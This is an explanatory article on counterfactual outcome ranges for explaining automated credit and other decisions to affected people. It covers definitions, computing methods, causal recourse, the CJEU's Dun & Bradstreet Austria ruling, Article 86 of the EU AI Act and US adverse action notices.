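# Counterfactual outcome ranges as a way to explain model decisions to affected people

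## What a counterfactual outcome range is

A counterfactual outcome range is the set of outcomes that an automated decision process would have produced for inputs close to a person's own. It is a way to explain the process's decision to that person. For example, a bank that turned down a borrower might tell her the incomes at which it would still have turned her down and the incomes at which it would have lent to her. Lenders, employers and public agencies use predictive models for such decisions, and the *affected person*, the one about whom a model makes or informs a decision, often learns little beyond the result. Work on these explanations belongs mainly to explainable machine learning but also draws heavily on law, psychology and philosophy.

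### One refusal, four disclosures

An invented loan applicant earns €31,000 a year, has €2,000 in savings and two open loans, and has spent 14 months in her job. The lender refuses her. In this example, the lender scores people with a simple formula: one point for every €1,000 of income, two for every €1,000 of savings and half a point for every month in the job, minus four for every open loan. It lends to people who score 40 or more, and she scores 31 + 4 + 7 − 8 = 34.

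The lender could give her any of four explanations.

| Disclosure | What the lender might write | What she could work out |
|---|---|---|
| Important features | "The main factors were your income, your open loans and your time in the job." | Which facts weighed most, but no amounts |
| One counterfactual point | "With an income of €40,000 you would have got the loan." | The outcome at €40,000, but not at €38,000 |
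| A range | "With everything else unchanged, we refuse below €37,000 and approve from €37,000 up." | The outcome at any income, as long as nothing else changes |
| The formula | The point values and the 40-point threshold | The outcome of any application at all |

The formula is probably the best of these for a model with four features, but real models are rarely so small. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses a toy example of a neural network trained on only three facts about law students, and even that network has 941 weights. Few applicants could do anything with those weights, and lenders would rarely want to disclose them.

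If an income of €40,000 would have been enough, it does not always follow that €45,000 would have been enough too, although readers will assume it does. It follows under the invented formula, but under a neural network or a large collection of decision trees the score can rise with income and then dip. A range is a claim about every input in an interval, so it takes more work to establish than a single point, and one counterexample refutes it.

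### Definitions

The *decision function* is the whole process that turns a person's data into an outcome, including the model, any prompt and the threshold. The definition includes the threshold because it can also change an outcome. If the lender raised its threshold from 40 points to 44 and kept the same scoring formula, the applicant would need an income of €41,000 instead of €37,000.

The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the outcome switches. For the applicant, it lies at €37,000 of income if nothing else changes, but at €33,000 if she first pays off one of her loans. The boundary depends on all four features, and an income range shows where it lies only for fixed values of the other three.

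A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed version of the person's input that would have received a different outcome. If x is her actual input, f is the decision function and d is a measure of distance, the explanation is the x′ that minimizes d(x, x′) while f(x′) ≠ f(x). The choice of d matters a great deal. An explanation is *valid* if it changes the outcome and *minimal* if no smaller change would. The €40,000 in the table is valid but not minimal.

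An *outcome range* states which outcomes f gives over a stated set of inputs near x. The set might be "incomes from €20,000 to €60,000, savings, loans and time in the job unchanged". Unless the set is stated, the applicant cannot know which inputs the claim covers. Often the range will have two edges, with applications refused below X and approved above Y. If the lender has tested €36,000 and €38,000 and nothing in between, X and Y should be those two figures.

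*Recourse* is a person's ability to obtain a better outcome by changing things they can change. The definition goes back to *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018), which adds that the model has to stay fixed. Others use the term more loosely. For example, *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) treats "recourse" as another name for a counterfactual explanation of an unfavourable outcome. It is better to distinguish the two, because "you would have got the loan if you were ten years younger" may be a valid counterfactual but offers no recourse.

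### Several techniques under one name

"Outcome range" is a convenient label for several techniques that give a person more than a single point, and their guarantees differ.

One technique is the *flipset* that Ustun and colleagues propose for credit refusals, a list of changes each of which would reverse the decision. Their made-up borrower could cut her credit cards from five to three, reduce her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account. Another is the *anchor*, a set of value ranges around the person's input within which most or all inputs get the same outcome. For the invented applicant, "income under €37,000, savings of €2,000 or less, two or more open loans, 14 months or less in the job" is an anchor without exceptions, because everyone within those ranges is refused. A third technique lets people try changes for themselves. Wachter and colleagues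 credit Citron and Pasquale with suggesting in 2014 that consumers should be able to enter "hypothetical alterations" to their credit histories and see the effect.

The term "counterfactual" has no single meaning. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, derive five types from nine formal requirements and find that nearly all existing methods produce only one of the five types. Two of the requirements show how a notice can mislead. The weak one requires that putting the new value into this person's application changes the outcome. The strong one requires that no application containing the new value gets the old outcome. An income of €37,000 meets the weak requirement for the applicant but fails the strong one, because someone else with €37,000 and four open loans would still be refused. The applicant would therefore mislead a friend if she passed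 on her notice as a general rule.

There is also a mathematical argument for regions over points. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts from all the decision functions that might have produced a given outcome. It calls an explanation informative if the functions that remain after the explanation are less able, as a group, to fit randomly assigned labels. One counterfactual point is not informative when the candidates include, say, decision trees of any depth, because a sufficiently flexible function can pass through that point and take any values elsewhere. An anchor without exceptions is informative because it fixes the outcome across a whole region. A counterfactual that is provably the nearest one is also informative, since every closer input must share the original outcome.

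This result supports ranges in general, but it gives less support to the single-feature ranges in the table. Günther and colleagues also state, without printing the proof, that the nearest change along a single feature is as uninformative about complicated functions as an arbitrary point. An income range covers only a line through a four-dimensional space. Unless the lender can also assure the applicant that its decision function is simple, she can infer almost nothing from the range about applications that also differ in savings or loans. The theorem concerns information in the abstract, though, and the range may still be useful to someone who only wants to know about her income.

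### The 2017 proposal and its three aims

Wachter and colleagues gave the idea of offering counterfactuals to affected people its present form. They were writing during a dispute over whether European data protection law grants a right to an explanation, and their proposal avoided that question. Most proposals at the time tried to convey a model's internal logic. Wachter and colleagues instead suggested describing how the outcome depends on outside facts. For example, a woman with an income of £30,000 would learn that £45,000 would have got her the loan. They wanted people to have such explanations on request for any automated decision, favourable or not, even if a human was also involved. They also preferred several diverse counterfactuals to the single closest one, which is a step towards a range.

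The original paper gives explanations three aims: to help a person understand why a decision was made, to give her grounds to contest it, and to show her what would have to change for a different result later. These aims differ more than the paper suggests, and a range that serves one can be useless for another.

A range is most useful for contesting a decision. Suppose the lender's figure for the applicant's income is out of date and she really earns €38,000. She can see from the range that she was refused because of the mistake. If she really earns €33,000, the lender's figure is still wrong, but she can see that correcting it would not get her the loan. With only the single point at €40,000, she could not tell in either case whether the correction would change the decision.

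Facts that nobody can change also matter for contesting a decision, as the law-student network shows. It predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, and Wachter and colleagues asked what would bring each of five students to an average prediction. For the two Black students in the sample, the counterfactual changed their race as well as their exam score. One of them, who scored 28, would have needed to score 33.5 and be white. This is worthless as advice but very strong evidence that the prediction depended on race, though Wachter and colleagues note that dependence alone does not prove unlawful discrimination. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged, however, is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

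An income range is true, but it only partly explains the decision. The applicant may well conclude that she was refused the loan because of her income. But having €5,000 in savings or paying off both existing loans would also have got her to 40 points, and each of these explains the refusal as well as the income figure does.

Getting a different result later is the hardest of the three. She must be able to change the relevant features, and the decision function must stay the same while she does. Wachter and colleagues address the second requirement by suggesting that a lender could freeze the model for her, or promise by contract to honour the counterfactual within a set period. Without such a commitment, the lender may no longer be using the model that the range describes by the time she has saved the money.

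### The model and the world

The third aim has a deeper difficulty. "With an income of €37,000 the lender would approve" is a counterfactual about the model, describing its output when one number changes and the others stay fixed. But the applicant wants to know what would happen in the world if she earned more.

If she takes a new job at €37,000, her time in the job drops to zero and her score becomes 37 + 4 + 0 − 8 = 33. This is a point lower than before, so the lender refuses her again. The range was accurate, but it was calculated with her time in the job fixed at 14 months. In a new job, she would need €44,000. If she stays in her current job for another year, she gains six points and gets the loan without any of the changes in the notice.

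Knock-on effects can also reduce the change a person needs to make. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a borrower with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, and a lender that requires salary plus five times balance to reach $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough to reach $225,000. A notice that gave the $100,000 figure would have overstated the required salary by $15,000. They prove that acting on a counterfactual explanation is sure to produce the promised input only when the features a person changes have no causal effect on the others.

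Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because an accurate one is very hard to build and even harder to explain to a lay reader. They also had the first two aims in mind, and for those aims the choice is right. An error in the lender's file about her income doesn't change her savings, so someone checking the file for mistakes needs the counterfactual that changes one entry and holds the rest fixed. The missing causal model is a problem only when the same sentence is used as advice.

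People read counterfactuals as advice. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to help a fictional friend, Tom, raise his salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000. A third also got a counterfactual for each of nine factors, some of them deliberately silly. One said that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a higher salary. People who saw the counterfactuals were clearly more willing to recommend the corresponding action, while the prediction alone made no detectable difference. The counterfactuals did not change how well people thought the factors predicted salary, so they apparently changed people's beliefs about what causes a higher salary. In a second experiment, a reminder that AI systems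 pick up correlations weakened the effect.

The parallel with a loan is imperfect because the lender acts on the applicant's score, whereas nobody pays Tom according to the prediction. It is therefore sensible for the applicant to want a higher score. Her likely mistakes are to assume that she can change one input without changing the others, or that anything that raises her score also makes her better able to repay.

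### When a language model decides

So far the input has been four numbers. A lender might instead put her whole application letter into a prompt and have a large language model return "approve" or "refuse". All the definitions still apply, but each is harder to use.

Free text has no separate income variable to adjust. One can change the income figure in the letter, but one can also reword the sentence around it, and it is not obvious which altered letters count as close to the original. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) measure closeness by how much of the wording is kept and how similar the meaning is. They do not claim that any edit they find is the smallest possible across all texts.

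The same letter can also get an approval on one run and a refusal on the next, because language models usually produce text by random sampling. If a letter stating €36,000 got an approval in seven runs out of ten, the boundary would be a band, and "refused below X, approved above Y" would have to leave a gap between X and Y where the result depends partly on chance.

Asking the model what would have changed its answer, instead of testing it, produces a *self-generated counterfactual*. This will nearly always read well, but it may not be *faithful*, meaning true to how the decision function behaves. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactuals. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and found larger ones considerably more reliable. They also found that prompting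 a model to name its key reasons first led to smaller edits, closer to the evidence humans had marked, but these edits changed the model's answer less often. Running the decision function again on the edited text checks whether a counterfactual is faithful. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this has to happen in a fresh context, where the model cannot see its earlier answer.

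## What the law says an affected person must be told

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), held that European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation, settling a dispute that Wachter and colleagues avoided in 2017. The court added that describing how different data would have changed the result might satisfy that right. Neither this ruling, nor the EU's AI Act, nor the US law on credit refusals expressly requires an outcome range, but some leave more room for one than others.

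### A phone contract for €10 a month

The case concerned a woman in Austria whom the court papers call CK. A mobile phone operator refused to give her, or extend, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as unable to afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. Until then it had told her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand from this how the company had arrived at her score. That ruling became final, but the company still gave her nothing more. The City of Vienna,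 which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK then sued the city in Vienna's Administrative Court.

The Vienna court found that the information CK received contradicted the assessment behind the refusal, which was a bigger problem than its lack of detail. The information, including the score, showed that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment rated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. CK could see that something was wrong because the disclosed score was so good. If it had been mediocre, she would have had little reason to doubt it.

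The court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

One of these intervals might show that the formula treats everyone aged 30 to 39 alike, but it would not show whether a 40-year-old would have got the phone contract, so it is not an outcome range. But CK could have calculated any outcome range from the formula, all the intervals and the operator's cut-off.

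The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the disclosure against other people's results. Richard de la Tour (2024), the Advocate General in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, describes this request in more detail than the judgment does. An Advocate General gives the judges an independent opinion that does not bind them. By his account, the company would have had to supply at least 25 comparable assessments, not anonymized, made around the same time with the same calculation rule. These would have let CK test whether the company had described its method truthfully, but they would also have exposed the finances of at least 25 strangers.

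### What the Court held

CK relied on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it, if the law authorizes it or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

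CK could demand this from the credit agency, even though the operator had turned her down, because a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. The Court had established this in an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, which Richard de la Tour summarizes.

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation. A company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from this duty. The court also compared language versions of the GDPR. The English text has "meaningful", while the Dutch and Portuguese have words for "useful" and the Romanian has "relevant", and the court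 decided that these meanings complement one another.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list. Under paragraph 59, a company cannot meet its duty merely by sending a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company can still disclose a formula along with an explanation. A very simple points system might be intelligible by itself, since the Court was writing about complex formulas.

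The words "actually applied" in paragraph 58 are the legal counterpart of faithfulness. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the assessment that led to the refusal, and why that assessment differed from the "equal weighting" result it had given CK. A clear account of a method the company did not use would fail this test. The same should be true of a language model's unfaithful account of its own decision.

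### Paragraph 62

*Profiling* is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's finances, health, work or other personal aspects. In the sentence most relevant to outcome ranges, the CJEU wrote that for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result.

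The Court wrote that the national court "could" find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, which does not mean that companies must provide one. It added "inter alia", so other kinds of explanation may also be sufficient. The Vienna court must judge the facts and decide. The Court's sentence covers only profiling of this sort, and a company that relies on it must still describe the procedure it actually applied.

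The Court's wording does not specify which data to vary, whether to vary them one at a time or together, or how far to vary them. Either a single counterfactual point or a range could fit this wording. A bare list of important factors probably could not, because "the extent to which" suggests some indication of amounts.

According to the Court, people need the explanation mainly so that they can express their point of view and contest the decision. This is a reason to include facts that a person cannot change, like race in the law-student example. If CK would have received a good rating as a man, a notice designed only to help people get a better outcome next time would omit that fact.

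The split between the agency and the operator causes another difficulty. The "result" in the judgment is the credit profile, and the agency can work out how different data would have changed it. But whether CK gets a phone contract also depends on the operator's cut-off, which the agency may not know. Each company then holds part of the decision function, and neither can state the outcome range for the contract alone. The Court did not discuss how they should cooperate.

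The Court also did not give CK a way to check the information she receives. Richard de la Tour had proposed that it should be complete enough for her to verify its accuracy and the existence of an objective link between the method and the result. The Court's formal answer does not include this test. The Court pointed out that people can check their personal data through a separate right in Article 15 to see those data. CK could therefore confirm that the agency had her correct address, but she could not confirm a claim that another address would have changed her score, because that requires running the model.

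### When the company claims a trade secret

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion because the competing interests must be weighed in each case.

Under paragraphs 74 to 76, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must hand the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides whether the person may see all of it or only part. Under the GDPR's preamble, that decision should not result in "a refusal to provide all information".

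The Vienna court had already noted that if only officials see the formula, the affected person may be unable to judge whether the explanation is accurate. Officials, however, can compare the formula with the explanation, which CK could never do. But this procedure starts only when a company claims secrecy. A company that gives a false explanation without claiming secrecy will not trigger it, although authorities have a general power to demand information.

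An outcome range is a reasonable compromise in such disputes because it tells the person something definite about her own case and reveals far less than the formula. A company might still object that a competitor could use enough of these ranges to help build a copy of the model. Under the judgment, the company would have to put that objection to the authority or court and could not decide for itself to withhold the range.

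### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text on its AI Act Service Desk, lets the person claim the explanation from the *deployer*, the organization that uses the AI system. For a loan, this would be the bank, even if another company built the model. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the "main elements" of the decision.

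The right covers high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. National Law Review, a legal news site, gives credit assessment, employment and education as examples. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in one important way, since it does not require a fully automated decision. Recital 171 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*, refers to decisions that rest "mainly" on a system's output. If a loan officer reads the file but usually follows the model's recommendation, the applicant might have a good claim under Article 86 but none under Article 22 of the GDPR.

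EU or national law can also create exceptions to Article 86, and the article applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, concludes that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. The European consumer organization BEUC takes the same view in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). If they are right, Article 86 mainly covers decisions in which a human plays a real part. Even some of those may fall under the GDPR, because the SCHUFA ruling extends it to scores that a later decision-maker relies on heavily.

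In a case like CK's, it would also be unclear who the deployer is, because the agency runs the scoring system but the operator makes the decision. Article 86 is written as if one organization does both.

The article does not mention counterfactuals or ranges, and a deployer could plausibly describe the "main elements" of a decision by naming a few factors. BEUC argues that the CJEU's reading of "meaningful" should carry over from the GDPR, which would bring in paragraph 62, which covers variations in the data. Recital 171 gives this argument some support, because it says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. But BEUC is campaigning for a strong right, and the two texts share little beyond the word "meaningful". BEUC's list of what deployers should disclose includes the system's purpose, the data it used and how it reached the outcome, but not what the outcome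 would have been with other data. BEUC wants the EU to issue guidelines on the article and to encourage companies to explain decisions before anyone asks.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a more detailed notice might help put parts of the AI Act into practice. Its sample notice, based on a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises a refused applicant to save at least 100 Deutschmarks and states the conditions under which this advice holds. More savings would do no harm and her housing is irrelevant, but a change of job might alter the outcome. This is close to an outcome range expressed in words, and it contains much more than Article 86 clearly requires.

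### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), took effect and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Its preamble explains that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

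On the simplest reading, the delay does not affect Article 86, because it covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that obligations outside the amendments keep their dates. *Article 86*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, still gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. The reasons for the delay also fit this reading, since a bank hardly needs a new technical standard to explain a refusal.

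Two other provisions make this doubtful. Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is part of the postponed Section 1. Until December 2027, there may be no systems that legally count as high-risk under it, and so none for Article 86 to cover.

Article 111(2) could be an even greater obstacle. The amended version, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before Chapter III starts to apply. The Act applies to their operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts the users of every Annex III system now in operation. A bank that kept its old model unchanged could remain exempt even after the delay ends in December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

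A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because the preamble discusses it in terms of providers, design changes and certification, and a duty to explain a decision to a customer is a different sort of obligation. For now, an affected person in the EU would be unwise to rely on Article 86 if she can use the GDPR, which the amendments leave intact. But the people who most need Article 86 are those who cannot use the GDPR because a human took a real part in the decision.

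### Adverse action notices in the United States

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals for about half a century. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that denies a consumer credit must give the "principal reasons" in an *adverse action notice*. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) identifies three purposes for these notices. They can reveal that a protected characteristic influenced the decision, reveal that the lender relied on wrong information, or show the person what they could do to get credit in future. Wachter and colleagues set similar aims for counterfactuals, but the law requires a list of reasons instead.

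Lenders commonly produce the list with a *feature attribution method* such as SHAP or LIME, which scores each feature by its relative contribution to the prediction. The lender then puts the highest-scoring features, usually up to four, in a letter. Cheon and colleagues note that this practice has become popular partly because it is simple and looks like a principled way to find the "principal reasons".

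A reason of this kind states the outcome only for the person's own input, so it is not a range. SHAP, for example, measures a feature's contribution against a baseline, such as an average applicant, and not by its distance from the decision boundary. Two lenders could both give "income" as the main reason for refusing an applicant who was $500 short at one and $50,000 short at the other. The applicant might even have been refused at any income, and Cheon and colleagues find that the reasons on such lists often offer no way to a better outcome.

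A range does not replace a statement of reasons. A lender might refuse an applicant mainly because she has missed several payments, even though it would have accepted her with twice her income. An income range would be accurate but would not disclose the principal reason, so a US lender that sent only the range could break the law. Adding the range to the list of reasons would be safer. The range would show how much one of the reasons mattered, and the list would stop the applicant from assuming that income was the only one.

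The three laws compare as follows.

| Law | What it requires | What it permits | What it leaves open about ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | On request, an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually applied in a solely automated decision with significant effects | For profiling, a national court may accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result | Which data to vary, how far and in what combination; who states the range when one company scores and another decides; how the person can check it |
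| AI Act, Article 86 | From the deployer, an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, if no other EU law gives the same right | A range as part of the explanation | Whether paragraph 62 of the CJEU's judgment carries over; whether the right applies before December 2027, or to older systems at all |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The principal reasons for a credit refusal | A range in addition to the reasons, but not in place of them | Whether to give any amounts, and for which features |

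## Choosing the nearby inputs and computing the range

The law does not specify which data to vary, how far to vary them, or in what combination. A lender has to decide all three before it can compute a range, and its choices can change what the same applicant learns about the same model. These choices are easiest to examine in models that take a fixed list of features, such as income, savings, open loans and time in current job, while free text needs other methods.

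### The nearest approved input

Most methods look for a single point, the closest input that the model would have approved. Let f(x) be the model's score for an input x, scaled so that 1 means approval. Wachter and colleagues search for the x′ that minimizes

λ(f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for falling short of approval, and d(x, x′) is the distance from the person's real input. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. If λ is very small, the best x′ is at or near x, so the computer raises λ in steps until f(x′) is close enough to 1.

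For a neural network, the computer can follow the slope of this sum downhill. A decision tree's score has no useful slope because it is flat except where it jumps. According to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, people commonly handle such models with evolutionary methods, which alter a pool of candidates at random and keep the best. Both approaches usually find a fairly close approved input, but neither is guaranteed to find the closest.

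Günther and colleagues (2025) call a counterfactual *strong* if it is provably the nearest and *weak* if it is just some input with a different outcome. They observe that practical software produces only weak ones. A lender that has found a weak counterfactual at €40,000 can tell the applicant that €40,000 would have been enough, but not that €40,000 was needed.

### How the distance changes the answer

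The invented applicant has 34 points and needs 40. Any one of four changes would give her enough points: €6,000 more income, €3,000 more savings, 12 more months in the job, or paying off both loans. Which change is nearest depends on the units. If the lender measures distance by adding up the differences between inputs, with money in euros and time in months, paying off both loans is nearest, at a distance of 2. If it counts time in years, another year in the job is nearest, at a distance of 1.

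Wachter and colleagues get around this by dividing each difference by the feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD for income is the median distance between each person's income and the median income. A change then counts as small if it is small compared with how much people typically differ. A few millionaires barely affect the MAD, though they would inflate a standard deviation. The formula fails if more than half of people share the same value, because the MAD is then zero.

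Using the MAD removes the dependence on units but makes the result depend on other customers. Suppose two lenders use the same points formula. At the first, the MADs are €8,000 for income, €1,500 for savings, 20 months for time in the job and one for the number of loans. The second is identical except that its customers' savings vary more, with a MAD of €6,000.

| Change that reaches 40 points | Distance in euros and months | Distance in euros and years | MAD distance, first lender | MAD distance, second lender |
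|---|---|---|---|---|
| €6,000 more income | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| €3,000 more savings | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 12 more months in the job | 12 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paying off both loans | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Nearest change** | Loans | Job | Job | Savings |

The first lender would tell her to wait a year and the second would tell her to save, although both would score her identically.

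The nearest application also depends on how the differences are added up. Adding absolute differences, as in the MAD formula, tends to put the whole change into one or two features, which keeps the notice short. If the first lender squared the differences before adding them, the nearest approved application would have an income of about €33,200, savings of about €2,160 and seven more months in the job. She would have to make all three changes, though each is modest.

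Amgoud and Cooper find that existing methods differ mainly in how they define closeness. Some minimize the number of features that change and others minimize the total size of the change, and the two can give different results. Wachter and colleagues wanted the choice of distance to reflect each case, including what the person is able to do, and did not claim that any one distance was right. They noted that philosophers have long debated, without consensus, how to measure the distance between possible worlds.

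An outcome range avoids part of this problem. A lender that gives the edge for each feature separately doesn't have to decide whether €3,000 of savings is "nearer" than a year in the job, because the applicant can decide that for herself. The lender still has to choose which features to include and how far to vary them.

### Which changes are feasible

A distance measure treats every direction alike, so the nearest approved input may describe a person who could not exist or whom the applicant could never become. Cheon and colleagues therefore restrict the search with *actionability constraints*, which people can state in ordinary language and a programmer can then turn into equations.

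| Constraint | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | Age cannot change | The notice tells someone to be ten years younger |
| One-way | A person's level of education can only rise | The notice tells someone to give up a degree |
| Whole numbers within limits | Late payments run from 0 to 12 | The notice asks for 1.4 late payments |
| Valid coding | Housing is exactly one of "own", "rent" or "other" | The notice describes someone who both owns and rents |
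| Logical | Without a savings account, the savings balance is zero | The notice asks for savings but no account |
| Causal | A longer account history means a higher age | The notice adds five years of history but leaves age unchanged |

A person's *reachable set* is the set of inputs she can get to under these rules. If she starts at x and deliberately changes one feature by v, she ends up at x + v + z(v), where z(v) is whatever else changes as a result.

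These constraints suit advice on how to get a better result next time, but they leave out facts such as age or race that may matter for contesting a decision. A lender that wants to support both needs the reachable set of nearby inputs for advice and a wider set, which includes immutable features, for checking the decision.

### Hidden assumptions and side effects

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue that these explanations are much more subjective than they look. Their criticism covers counterfactuals as well as the lists of reasons that American lenders send, because both highlight some features and leave out others. They identify several assumptions behind them:

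- A change in a feature corresponds to something a person can actually do.
- The spread of the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale.
- The features matter only for this one decision.
- The model stays the same over time, responds to each feature in one direction only and has just two outcomes.

Feasibility constraints deal with part of the first assumption. They can rule out impossible changes, but they do not specify which action would produce a given change. The applicant could raise her savings by working overtime, selling her car or borrowing from a bank, and the bank loan would lower her score by four points.

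The MAD distance depends on the common scale. The second lender points her towards saving because its other customers' savings vary a lot, which has no bearing on how hard it is for her to save. Cheon and colleagues partly fix this by letting a lender rate the difficulty of each change, so that easier changes come first. But the lender seldom knows how difficult each change is for her. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here, since a lender that wanted to respect a person's autonomy would have to learn or assume a great deal about her life. A lender needs to know less about her to give a range, because she weighs the difficulty of the changes herself.

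The problem with the third assumption has no technical solution. An applicant who receives a means-tested benefit might lose it if she built up the savings the lender wants to see, and the lender's model contains no information about benefits. A lender can test much of the fourth assumption, however. It can check whether approval continues as income rises and report the result in the notice.

Karimi and colleagues object more specifically to holding the other features fixed. Their example of the borrower who saves part of her raise showed that the nearest approved input can overstate what a person has to do. They would instead search for the action that takes the least effort, using a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on others.

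Suppose people in the applicant's position keep savings equal to a tenth of their income, plus or minus a personal amount. She earns €31,000 and has €2,000 in savings, so her personal amount is −€1,100. One keeps that amount fixed, sets her income to a new value, recalculates her savings and scores the result. With an income of €36,000, she would have €2,500 in savings and exactly 40 points. Under an ordinary income range, she would need €37,000.

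But the advice fails if the equation is wrong for her. For example, if she spends the whole raise, she will have 39 points at €36,000 and the lender will refuse her again. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* acknowledges that such causal models are often unknown and must be estimated from data or specified by experts. Wachter and colleagues proposed a simpler method, changing income and career together so that the counterfactual describes a realistic future. Cheon and colleagues include only causal effects that nobody would dispute, such as the link between account history and age.

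The cautious approach is probably best for a lender. The lender can state which features it held fixed and how much they can change before the promised outcome no longer holds. It doesn't need a theory of how the applicant saves, but it does need to know the outcomes across a region of inputs, which is harder than finding a single point.

### Reachable sets and responsiveness scores

Cheon and colleagues measure how much a feature can do for a person by counting. The *responsiveness score* of feature j is the share of feasible changes to that feature that produce the desired outcome:

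μⱼ(x) = (number of inputs in Rⱼ(x) that the model approves) / (number of inputs in Rⱼ(x))

Here Rⱼ(x) is the set of inputs the person can reach by changing feature j, allowing for any other features that change as a result. Calculating the score requires only the model's outcomes, so the method works for any model.

Their worked example is a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor, whom the model refuses. These are all the inputs this person can reach:

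| Open loans | Guarantor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (now) | No | Refused |
| 2 | No | Approved |
| 1 | No | Refused |
| 0 | No | Approved |
| 3, 2, 1 or 0 | Yes | Approved |

Changing only the number of loans gives three possible inputs, and the model approves two of them, so the score for loans is 2/3. Adding a guarantor gives one input, which the model approves, so the score for the guarantor is 1. Age cannot change, so its score is 0.

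Fewer loans are not always better in this example. With no guarantor, the person would be refused with their current three loans, approved with two, refused with one and approved with none. An outcome range would show this clearly. A notice that said "you have too many loans" would be dangerously misleading, and so would the score of 2/3 without the table behind it.

A score of 2/3 is the chance of success for someone who picks one of the feasible changes at random. People don't choose at random, so it isn't the person's own chance of success. Paying off one loan, for example, is easier than paying off three, and it works. A score of 1 for the guarantor also doesn't measure whether the person knows anyone willing to act as guarantor.

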